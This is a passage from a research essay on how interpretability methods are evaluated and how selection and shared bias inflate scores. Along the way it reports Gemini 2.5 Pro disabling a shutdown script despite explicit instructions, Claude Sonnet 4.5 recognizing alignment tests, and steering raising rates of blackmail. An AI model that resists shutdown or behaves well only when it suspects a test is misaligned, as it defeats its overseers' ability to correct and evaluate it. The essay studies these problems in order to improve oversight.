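One possible repair is to score explanations with a separate model that has learned to read fragments. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, built such an evaluator, called EVAL-X, to catch a particular kind of cheating. Some classifiers consist of an extractor, which picks a few words from the text, and a predictor, which sees only those words. If the two train together, the extractor can work out the answer itself and pass it on in code, for example by picking a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictions are accurate, but the selected words explain nothing. (The private codes that Dingeto found between the verbalizer and reconstructor of small NLAs are a similar failure.)

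EVAL-X learns to predict the true label from randomly masked texts, so it can handle fragments but hasn't learned how the extractor encodes the label in its selections. If EVAL-X's accuracy on the selected words is much lower than the classifier's, the words probably encode the answer. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a drop of 10%.

They then found two ways to pass it. Their simpler method counts how often each word appears under each label in the training data. When the classifier labels a review positive, the method highlights the review's words that are most typical of positive reviews. It uses nothing about the classifier except its final answer. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate with one highlighted word, 83.7% with ten, and 92.4% with 100. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, and the ten-word result was close enough to that to pass.

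With a copy of EVAL-X, the other method needs only one word, because the builder can try the words of a review until one produces the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without a copy, using the votes of four imitations they trained on the same data. The resulting highlights passed the accuracy test when they had 50 or more words.

The word-counting result is weaker evidence than the wrapper. Words typical of positive reviews are reasonable evidence that a review is positive, and Jethani and colleagues cared more about justifying the label than about explaining the classifier. Still, a reader learns nothing from those words about why this classifier gave its answer. In practice, the imitation result means that hiding the evaluator from the builder isn't enough if the builder can train a similar one. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen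 and Ranganath, 2024) later examined what exactly counts as encoding.

### What the builder is free to change

A critic could reply that these are deliberate tricks. Nobody who tunes a prompt or compares two attribution methods trains a case detector, so the wrapper can't show that ordinary tuning does any harm. Hsia and colleagues object to calling such work "gaming", because a benchmark exists to make people optimize it. Lowering the error on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision. It is fair to expect the same of any benchmark, and comprehensiveness fails that standard. But the standard doesn't tell a reader whether the gain in a particular paper reflects a real improvement.

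That depends on what the builder was free to change. Comprehensiveness can rise because the highlighted words changed or because the model did. The wrapper changes only the model's confidence on fragments, not the highlights, so none of its gain can come from better explanations. Zhou and Shah's beam search changes only the highlights, so it can raise the score only by finding words whose removal lowers this model's confidence, which is at least a fact about the model. This is probably why its explanations also did well on most of the metrics it did not target.

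The two results are therefore compatible. Comprehensiveness can help rank explanations of a fixed model, but it means very little once the builder also controls how the model behaves on fragments. Even a fixed model may respond oddly to fragments, since they are unlike its training data. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this problem but leave it to future work.

Models can also differ in their response to fragments without anyone intending it. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found that on one dataset the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They illustrate the cause with two tiny models that take four inputs, all equal to 1:

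f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The weights are the true importance values, so a perfect explanation ranks the inputs by weight. Removing the inputs one at a time in that order lowers f₁ by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages 0.75. The totals for f₂ are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the one for f₂ gets a better score because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

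Suppose a developer fine-tunes a classifier to be more interpretable and keeps the version with the highest comprehensiveness. That version may score highest only because it relies on fewer words, with explanations no more accurate than before. This can happen without any attempt to game the score. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare comprehensiveness across models. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input, which they estimate with a beam search inspired by Zhou and Shah's. Comparing methods that explain the same model on the same inputs is much safer because their scores already share these limits.

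SAE builders can change the explainer prompt without changing the latents, but a new dictionary size or sparsity level produces different latents. If the autointerpretability score then rises, the new latents may just be easier to describe, without capturing more of what the model computes.

Builders also have to choose among many ways to remove part of an input. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a score for which lower is better. They replaced the important pixels in two ways that researchers commonly use. With random noise, the method called saliency came first with 20.23 and one called LRP came last with 25.19. With blurring, LRP came first with 19.31 and saliency scored 22.96.

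Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of setting as an attack, in which someone searches the accepted settings for the one that most favors a given method. A well-meaning researcher who tries both settings and reports the one that makes the method look better will publish the same ranking as the attacker. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking methods across many settings. Their experiments show how much the choice can change the result, but not how often researchers pick the favorable setting.

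### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have better evidence on how often honest researchers make this mistake. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually pick a few for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data to select the voxels and to analyze them.

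In a demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to pick voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks like a proper test. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

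They got equivalent results from random numbers. After they corrected the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%. The task finding was therefore spurious and the object finding was real but exaggerated, which could not be seen from the original results. Giving the explainer and the scorer separate snippets doesn't prevent this problem if the builder used both sets to choose the settings.

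Of 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind. Some of the distortions may be small or affect only a side result, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and authors and editors have little reason to look for an error that makes results look better.

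In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned why many papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a personality trait or emotion. Both kinds of measurement are so noisy that even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.74. They collected survey responses about the methods used in 53 papers. In 28 of those papers, researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the trait or emotion, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

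Vul and colleagues illustrate the error with a weather station in Alaska whose temperature readings correlated at −0.87 with the price changes of a set of stocks. They had checked 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and kept the ones that matched best. A stricter significance threshold makes it less likely that a selected stock or voxel is pure noise, but the reported correlation is still too high, because the stock or voxel was selected partly by luck.

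Other neuroscientists disputed how new the problem was and what caused it. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and its main points familiar. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed this mainly on combining small samples with strict thresholds. If that is right, interpretability researchers should worry most about loops that use small, noisy tests. The practice continued in neuroscience despite the 2009 warnings. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimated that circular reasoning had affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over the previous decade.

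The usual remedy is to select a method on one half of the data and measure the gain on the other. This removes the part of the gain due to chance, but it doesn't help if the score is a poor measure of quality. For example, Hsia and colleagues trained their case detector on one set of reviews and still got inflated scores on another.

### Comparing with a random network

Also in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond. They were criticizing standard analyses for running thousands of tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar but deeper problem. Attribution maps, SAEs and several other methods have produced plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

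The paper proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis, for example that a random network with the same architecture would have given an equally good result. The researcher runs the method on the trained network, runs it again on B random networks, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches the trained one.

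The paper tests this on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative movie reviews far better than guessing. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

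The other layers may still contain the information despite these results, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each input word and survives a pass through random layers. The difference between the two accuracies measures what the trained layers add. The test can also confirm a finding, as it did in a third experiment where probes predicted the location of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word representations and randomized only the layers above them, and the trained model's final layers still did clearly better.

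When a builder uses a score to select a method's settings, comparing the trained network with random networks is fair only if the builder tunes the settings the same way on both. A builder who tries twenty settings on the trained network but only one on each random network gives the trained network nineteen extra chances to score well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this test a low bar. Its larger concern is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. Searching through more candidates makes it more likely that a spurious one will fit. The highest-scoring explanation of a trained network can be wrong even when that network easily outscores every random one. The paper is sympathetic to judging explanations by their practical usefulness instead, but it warns that a usefulness benchmark can also produce spurious explanations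 if it doesn't include a comparison with random networks.

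## The case for judging methods by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, measuring progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but the researchers could not tell how much that mattered, because perfect reconstruction of the activations was out of reach and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that they would have learned much more from practical tasks in the same time, and they urge other researchers to judge their methods by such tasks.

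### Choosing a goal and a task

Nanda and colleagues start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, which they call a North Star. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can rarely study such a goal directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they pick a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress toward the goal. Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by whether success at it should convince the researcher that the goal is closer. Lower reconstruction error fails this criterion, in their view, because no clear goal corresponds to it.

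Researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more elaborate only if those fail. Autointerpretability scores don't compare a method with these simpler ones. A fuzzing score of 0.76 is higher than the 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions, but researchers can't tell from it whether they would have learned just as much without an SAE.

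The team followed its own rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted being shut down. While working through a set of math problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before finishing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. If so, a clearer instruction should solve the problem, so they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then always complied, and they stopped there without looking inside it. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

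### Steering a model that recognizes its tests

The team's main example of a successful project comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. The model may therefore have behaved well because it has good character or because it recognized the tests.

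Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove the suspicion with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. One of the simplest came from a single pair of sentences:

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario") − h("The following is a real scenario")

h′ = h − αv

Here h stands for the model's activations and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting v should push the model toward treating the scenario as real. With steering, the model mentioned tests less often, and some directions made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Under most settings the rate was between 0% and 5%, and random directions had neither effect. Even the highest rate was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%.

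The steering experiment measures what the model does, which an autointerpretability score would not have measured. If an SAE has a latent described as "awareness of being tested", a builder could raise the score by finding a latent that is easier to describe, whether or not the model uses that latent to decide anything. Nanda and colleagues therefore give more weight to a finding that a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail than to a finding that a latent has causal effects and seems, from its top examples, to represent test awareness.

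Evidence from behavior can mislead too. The vector might itself contain something related to misbehavior, in which case steering would cause the misbehavior it seems to uncover. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but say researchers must check for it. The random directions show only that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't have the same effect.

They also say that a builder may adjust the vector until the model stops mentioning tests, but must not tune it to produce more misbehavior. This only partly separates the score used to select the vector from the score reported, because many vectors stop all mention of tests without causing any blackmail, and the builder still has to choose among them. The "roughly 8%" that Nanda and colleagues cite is near the top of the range that Anthropic found, so a reader who sees only that figure will overestimate the typical effect.

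### When a task stops tracking its goal

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law also applies to proxy tasks. Their example is a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a task when success at it no longer indicates progress toward the goal.

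This advice doesn't cover how a researcher would notice the drift, how often to check for it, or who should check. That gap is hard to fill because nobody can measure progress toward a goal that concerns future models, so researchers can only compare one proxy with another. Anthropic's alignment tests were a proxy that had stopped working, and the problem was obvious because the rate of misbehavior fell unexpectedly to zero and the model wrote that it suspected a test. If the model had recognized the tests without writing that down, and had still misbehaved 3% of the time, researchers might have mistaken the result for an ordinary improvement.

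A task can also be flawed from the start if investigators can solve it without learning anything about the model's internals. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues praise this as a task that tests understanding directly, but they admit in a footnote that the investigators received a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The auditing benchmark for NLAs had a similar weakness when agents could search the pretraining text.

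### The case for research without an immediate use

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects to asking for a use in advance. He argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before working out the theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

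Ngo's argument is strong as advice on what to study, but weaker as an objection to checking results with proxy tasks. Astronomers could test Newton's mechanics long before engineers used it to launch satellites. Nanda and colleagues accept that kind of test, which a finding can pass without having a practical use, because any falsifiable prediction can serve as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply.

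*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, raises a different objection, that a method can improve a chosen metric without teaching researchers anything real about the model, and vice versa. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than rewording a prompt, so if every project has to beat prompting on a task, projects will survive because they beat it, regardless of what they revealed. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is an example of success on a task without much understanding. Nanda and colleagues themselves classify it as control rather than interpretability, and say the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. They count this in the method's favor, since it worked anyway.

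The blog post uses NLAs as its example and predicts that they will fail on both counts in the long run. It quotes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who acknowledged that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation and that the verbalizer may describe structure that isn't there. These limitations are a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand the model. The case against the usefulness of NLAs is weaker, because agents with an NLA did better than the baselines on the auditing benchmark, and NLAs helped diagnose unwanted behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

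*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata, makes the most ambitious case for studying networks for their own sake. Cammarata started the neuron-description project at OpenAI that Bills and colleagues published. He argues that the field adopted SAEs because it misread its early evidence. Neurons in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to mix unrelated things, and one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they have too few neurons, and that a second model is needed to separate them. Cammarata instead attributes the apparent mixing to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

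If Cammarata is right, the example strengthens the case for basic research. Researchers could have learned from poor results on proxy tasks that SAEs were disappointing, but probably not that they had given up on neurons for a bad reason. Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

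Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but he warns against optimizing this figure, which depends on how one defines a single job. One of his tools made a neuron for the Titanic appear to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

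Basic researchers still need some way to check their findings, and without a practical task they tend to return to automated scores. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, evaluates its neuron descriptions partly by detection and simulation, so its results are exposed to the same selection loop as SAE results.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want part of the field to pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how large that part should be. They expect too many researchers to choose undirected research because many find it the most appealing. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were taking the pragmatic approach, while its page on *Reverse engineering*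 estimated that 100 to 200 were trying to work out networks' mechanisms in full. These estimates confirm that the pragmatists were outnumbered, but they don't show that the balance was wrong.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction a year later. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehavior that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

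One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This affects DeepMind's rule of trying simple methods first, because reading the model's reasoning is a simple method, and it solved the Gemini shutdown case. If it becomes less effective, methods that read activations will look better by comparison even if they haven't improved.

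Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, though they can catch problems that monitoring outputs would miss. Both statements are consistent with the evidence that NLAs often get the general theme right and the details wrong. A false alarm only requires someone to take a second look, so a tool can be worth running well before its individual claims can be trusted.

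### What a practical task removes from the loop

When two automated scores share a definition of quality, a practical task can provide a check that doesn't depend on that definition. For example, whether a model commits blackmail doesn't depend on how generously a scorer reads a vague description, and a method can't do better on that task by producing text that language models rate highly. The check is less independent when a language model grades the outcome, as in the NLA auditing benchmark.

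A builder can still use a practical task to select a method. Nanda and colleagues even recommend that inventors of new methods "hill-climb on the problem", though they caution against overfitting to small samples. Suppose a builder trains thirty lie detectors, tries each on transcripts of models lying about faked software tests, and keeps the best. The task is now a selection score. Part of the chosen detector's lead may be luck, which new transcripts of the same kind would reveal. But the detector may also be responding to talk about software tests rather than to lying, in which case it would do just as well on the new transcripts. The builder would have to test it on lies about other subjects to discover this.

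Nanda and colleagues also allow researchers in exploratory projects to choose the proxy task after they have their insight. This is reasonable for deciding whether to continue a project, but it provides weaker evidence because the researcher can pass over tasks on which the insight fails. Writing down the prediction before running the experiment would help, if the researcher also reports the failures.

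One of the team's earlier projects avoided most of these problems. Researchers using SAEs to study false answers found latents that seemed to fire only on people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering with these latents made the model give made-up answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Nanda and colleagues note that anyone could find a vector that disrupts a model's "I don't know" by searching for one, but they were persuaded because the researchers had found these latents without reference to refusing to answer.

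Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but of little help during the research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. This habit gives him similar protection, but the check stays independent only as long as its result doesn't influence the method. If a method fails and its builder adjusts it and runs the check again, the builder has begun using the check to select the method.

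## How much selection alone can raise a score

A short calculation shows how much a score should rise when a builder keeps the best of many versions, how much of that rise would also appear in a second, related score, and how much reflects real improvement.

### A model of the selection loop

Suppose every version has a selection score S and a reporting score R, both measured as differences from the average version:

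S = Q + B + N

R = Q + B + N′

Q is the version's real quality, which nobody can observe directly. B is shared bias, such as the extra credit a version earns because its descriptions are vague and the scorer accepts vague descriptions too easily. N is noise, which comes from the particular test snippets and from randomness in the scorer's answers. The reporting score has fresh noise N′ because the builder runs it on new data. Assume that all these terms are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation of the selection score is then

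s = √(σ_Q² + σ_B² + σ_N²)

where the three terms under the root are the variances of quality, bias and noise.

Let c be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly with n, from about 0.56 for two draws to 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the builder keeps the version with the highest selection score out of n, the expected value of that score is c × s above average.

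When several independent normal terms add up to an unusually high total, each one contributes on average in proportion to its variance. If quality supplies a third of the variance in S, it also supplies a third of the winner's lead. The expected gains are therefore

selection score: c × s

reporting score: c × (σ_Q² + σ_B²) / s

real quality: c × σ_Q² / s

With 20 versions and all three variances equal to 1, s is about 1.73. The gain is 3.23 on the score used for selection and 2.16 on the second score, but the real gain is 1.08. The gain on the second score is therefore two thirds of the original, although only one third is real. A paper with these results would look careful, because gains usually shrink a little on new data and most of this one remained.

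These variances are illustrative. Running the same test again measures the noise, but measuring the shared bias would require knowing the real quality, and nobody has done it. The table shows how much the answer depends on that bias, again for the best of 20 versions.

| Quality variance | Bias variance | Noise variance | Gain on selection score | Gain on reporting score | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
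| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.23 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.57 | 3.81 | 0.76 |

If the versions differ in quality and the scores have no bias, the builder sees gains of 2.64 and 1.32, and the second is entirely real. The builder would see the same gains, with no real improvement, if the versions were equally good and differed only in bias. The builder therefore can't determine from these two scores alone which case applies.

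The real share of the gain on the reporting score is σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²). This fraction doesn't depend on the noise or the number of versions, so a larger fresh test measures the gain more precisely, but the gain still includes the shared bias.

The model probably overestimates the gains from routine tuning. Twenty prompts that differ by a few words have similar quality and make similar errors, so their scores vary less and selecting the highest one gains less. These smaller gains are no more trustworthy, though, because similar prompts may differ less in quality than in how well they happen to suit the scorer.

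### How much noise alone can add

The first row of the table is the easiest to check against real measurements. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE benchmarks, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise.

The autointerpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The best of 20 such runs should beat the average by 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.007, which is less than 1% of the score. This is well below the gains of 0.03 or more that Paulo and colleagues got from a larger explainer or a better choice of snippets, although they used a different version of the test.

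Targeted probe perturbation is much noisier. This benchmark trains simple classifiers to recognize, for example, different professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. With 50 latents removed, the score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. The best of 20 runs would score about 0.039 above that average, an apparent improvement of 42% even though the SAE is the same in every run.

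Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Chanin calculates that the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so the gain of 0.039 could be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.11. The corresponding range for the autointerpretability score is about 0.004 to 0.022, which is modest even at the top.

Averaging several runs of each version reduces the gain from selection alone. The average of five runs has a fifth of the variance of a single run, which would cut the expected gain on targeted probe perturbation from 0.039 to about 0.018. But rerunning a test on a finished SAE doesn't capture the noise from training. Training with the same settings from different random starts produces different SAEs, so a builder who trains each version once may select one that scored well because of its random start.

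### Pipeline choices compared with SAE architecture

Chanin repeated one fixed procedure, but two research groups rarely use the same one. In a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these differences matter, using SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

They varied four parts of the pipeline:

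- The text corpus was the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- The random draw picked ten snippets from the 100 that activated a latent most strongly, and they made five draws.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases with the same meaning.

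For comparison, they also tested three SAE architectures while holding the pipeline fixed. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

The four metrics were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each snippet expresses the described concept, and purity is high if the clearest snippets also activate the latent most.

The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent.

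| Metric and model | Corpus | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity, Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
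| Purity, Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Architecture accounts for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for a few entries, including the 59% for simulation on Pythia mentioned earlier, but the conclusion is the same with either set. The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they show the relative sizes of these five sources and leave out lasting differences between latents.

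Some of the corpus effect is legitimate, because a latent that responds to legal language should be easier to explain from one corpus than from another. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and differences in corpus content don't justify the variation caused by the random draw.

The three designs may still differ in interpretability despite the small share for architecture, because a noisy pipeline will hide small differences. On Pythia, the largest difference was on simulation, where the standard design averaged 0.756 and the Matryoshka design averaged 0.602. The two scored almost the same on fuzzing. A builder with four metrics to choose from could find one that favors almost any design.

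Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. This is true of detection, whose average on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over the five draws, and it fits the low noise that Chanin found in a similar test. It is not true of simulation:

| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
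| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

These swings are far larger than the gap between any two architectures. They can't come from independent random errors in each latent's score, since those would nearly cancel out in an average over more than 150 latents. The two models are unrelated, yet their scores rise and fall together, so some feature of each draw probably shifted all the latents at once. Testing more latents won't remove this error, but testing every version on the same draw will, because the shift then affects all versions equally. The risk is greatest when a builder compares a new SAE with a score from someone else's paper.

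### Why choosing latents is riskier

Papers often show a few latents with excellent scores, and researchers pick high-scoring latents to steer a model or to trace how it reaches an answer. Noise affects this kind of selection much more than it affects a comparison of averages.

Selection can raise a single latent's score far more than a method's average score, because averaging over many latents cancels most of their independent errors and because there are far more latents to choose from than versions of a method. Suppose the noise in one latent's score has a standard deviation of 0.10. The noise in an average over 1,000 latents then has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good SAEs raises the average score by about 0.006. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good latents raises the score by 3.24 × 0.10, or 0.32.

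Van der Ben and colleagues measured this risk in two ways. The first was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. In the selection model, with latents in place of versions, it corresponds to

ICC = (σ_Q² + σ_B²) / s²

This is the fraction of a winner's lead that should reappear in a new test. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. The values across random draws were as follows.

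| ICC across random draws | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Detection scores on Pythia averaged about 0.62, with a standard deviation between latents of about 0.055. If the model holds, the best of 20 latents should score about 0.72 in the first test, a lead of 0.10, but keep only 18% of that lead and score about 0.64 in the next. For simulation and purity, none of the lead should survive. (The overall shifts between draws also lower the ICC for these two metrics, and a shift that affects every latent equally does not change their ranking.)

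The second measure does not have that problem, because it uses only the rankings. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best latents under one draw with the ten best under another and divided the overlap by the amount expected by chance. On Pythia and Apertus respectively, the overlap was 0.8 and 1.0 times chance for simulation, 2.1 and 1.0 for detection, 1.7 and 2.2 for purity, and 6.2 and 4.5 for fuzzing. In a pool of 250 latents, an average of 0.4 would appear on both lists by chance. An overlap of twice chance is therefore still less than one latent out of ten, and even the best result for fuzzing is only about two.

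The rankings looked much more stable when only the wording of the explanation changed and the test snippets stayed the same. For detection on Pythia, the overlap was 43 times chance, or about nine latents out of ten. A researcher who checked a top-ten list this way would wrongly conclude that it was reliable. Fuzzing, by contrast, was the steadiest metric across draws but the most sensitive to wording, which is worrying because builders use the score to choose explainer prompts.

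Latent 2208 in the Pythia SAE shows that the explanation itself may matter little to the simulation score. In all five draws, the explainer described the latent in nearly the same words, usually as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. A paper could have presented this latent as a success using the second draw or called it uninterpretable using the last. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test snippets caused the differences. Measuring how similar the explanations are would not have revealed this variation in simulation scores.

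They recommend that researchers repeat an evaluation on several random draws and report the ICC or the overlap of the top latents, along with the corpus, the sampling method and the explainer. This would catch many lucky winners but not shared bias, which repeats from draw to draw and so raises the ICC just as real quality does. The study is limited to one scorer, one layer of each model and at most 267 latents per condition. Each detection score used only about ten activating and ten random snippets, so scores from a larger test of each latent should vary less.

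### When more selection makes the result worse

In the model with independent normal terms, real quality always rises with the selection score, only more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the reward models that grade answers during training, calls this regressional Goodhart. It also reports cases in which the true reward stopped rising and then fell as the proxy kept improving. The model with independent normal terms cannot produce such a fall, so at least one of its assumptions must have been wrong in those cases.

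One assumption is that the error has nothing to do with quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it while keeping the normal distributions. If v is the variance of quality, w the variance of the total error and k the covariance between them, the real share of the gain on the selection score is

(v + k) / (v + w + 2k)

With v = 1, w = 2 and k = 0, the share is one third, as in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider only errors with a smaller variance than quality, and the share is then always positive. The standard formula for normal variables also covers larger errors, for which the share can be negative. Suppose the scorer gives higher scores to vague descriptions, while better versions tend to produce precise ones. Let the variances of quality, bias and noise be 1, 4 and 1, and let the correlation between quality and bias be −0.8.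 Of 20 versions, the one with the highest selection score is then 3.1 above average on that score and 2.0 above average on the reporting score, but its real quality is 0.7 below average.

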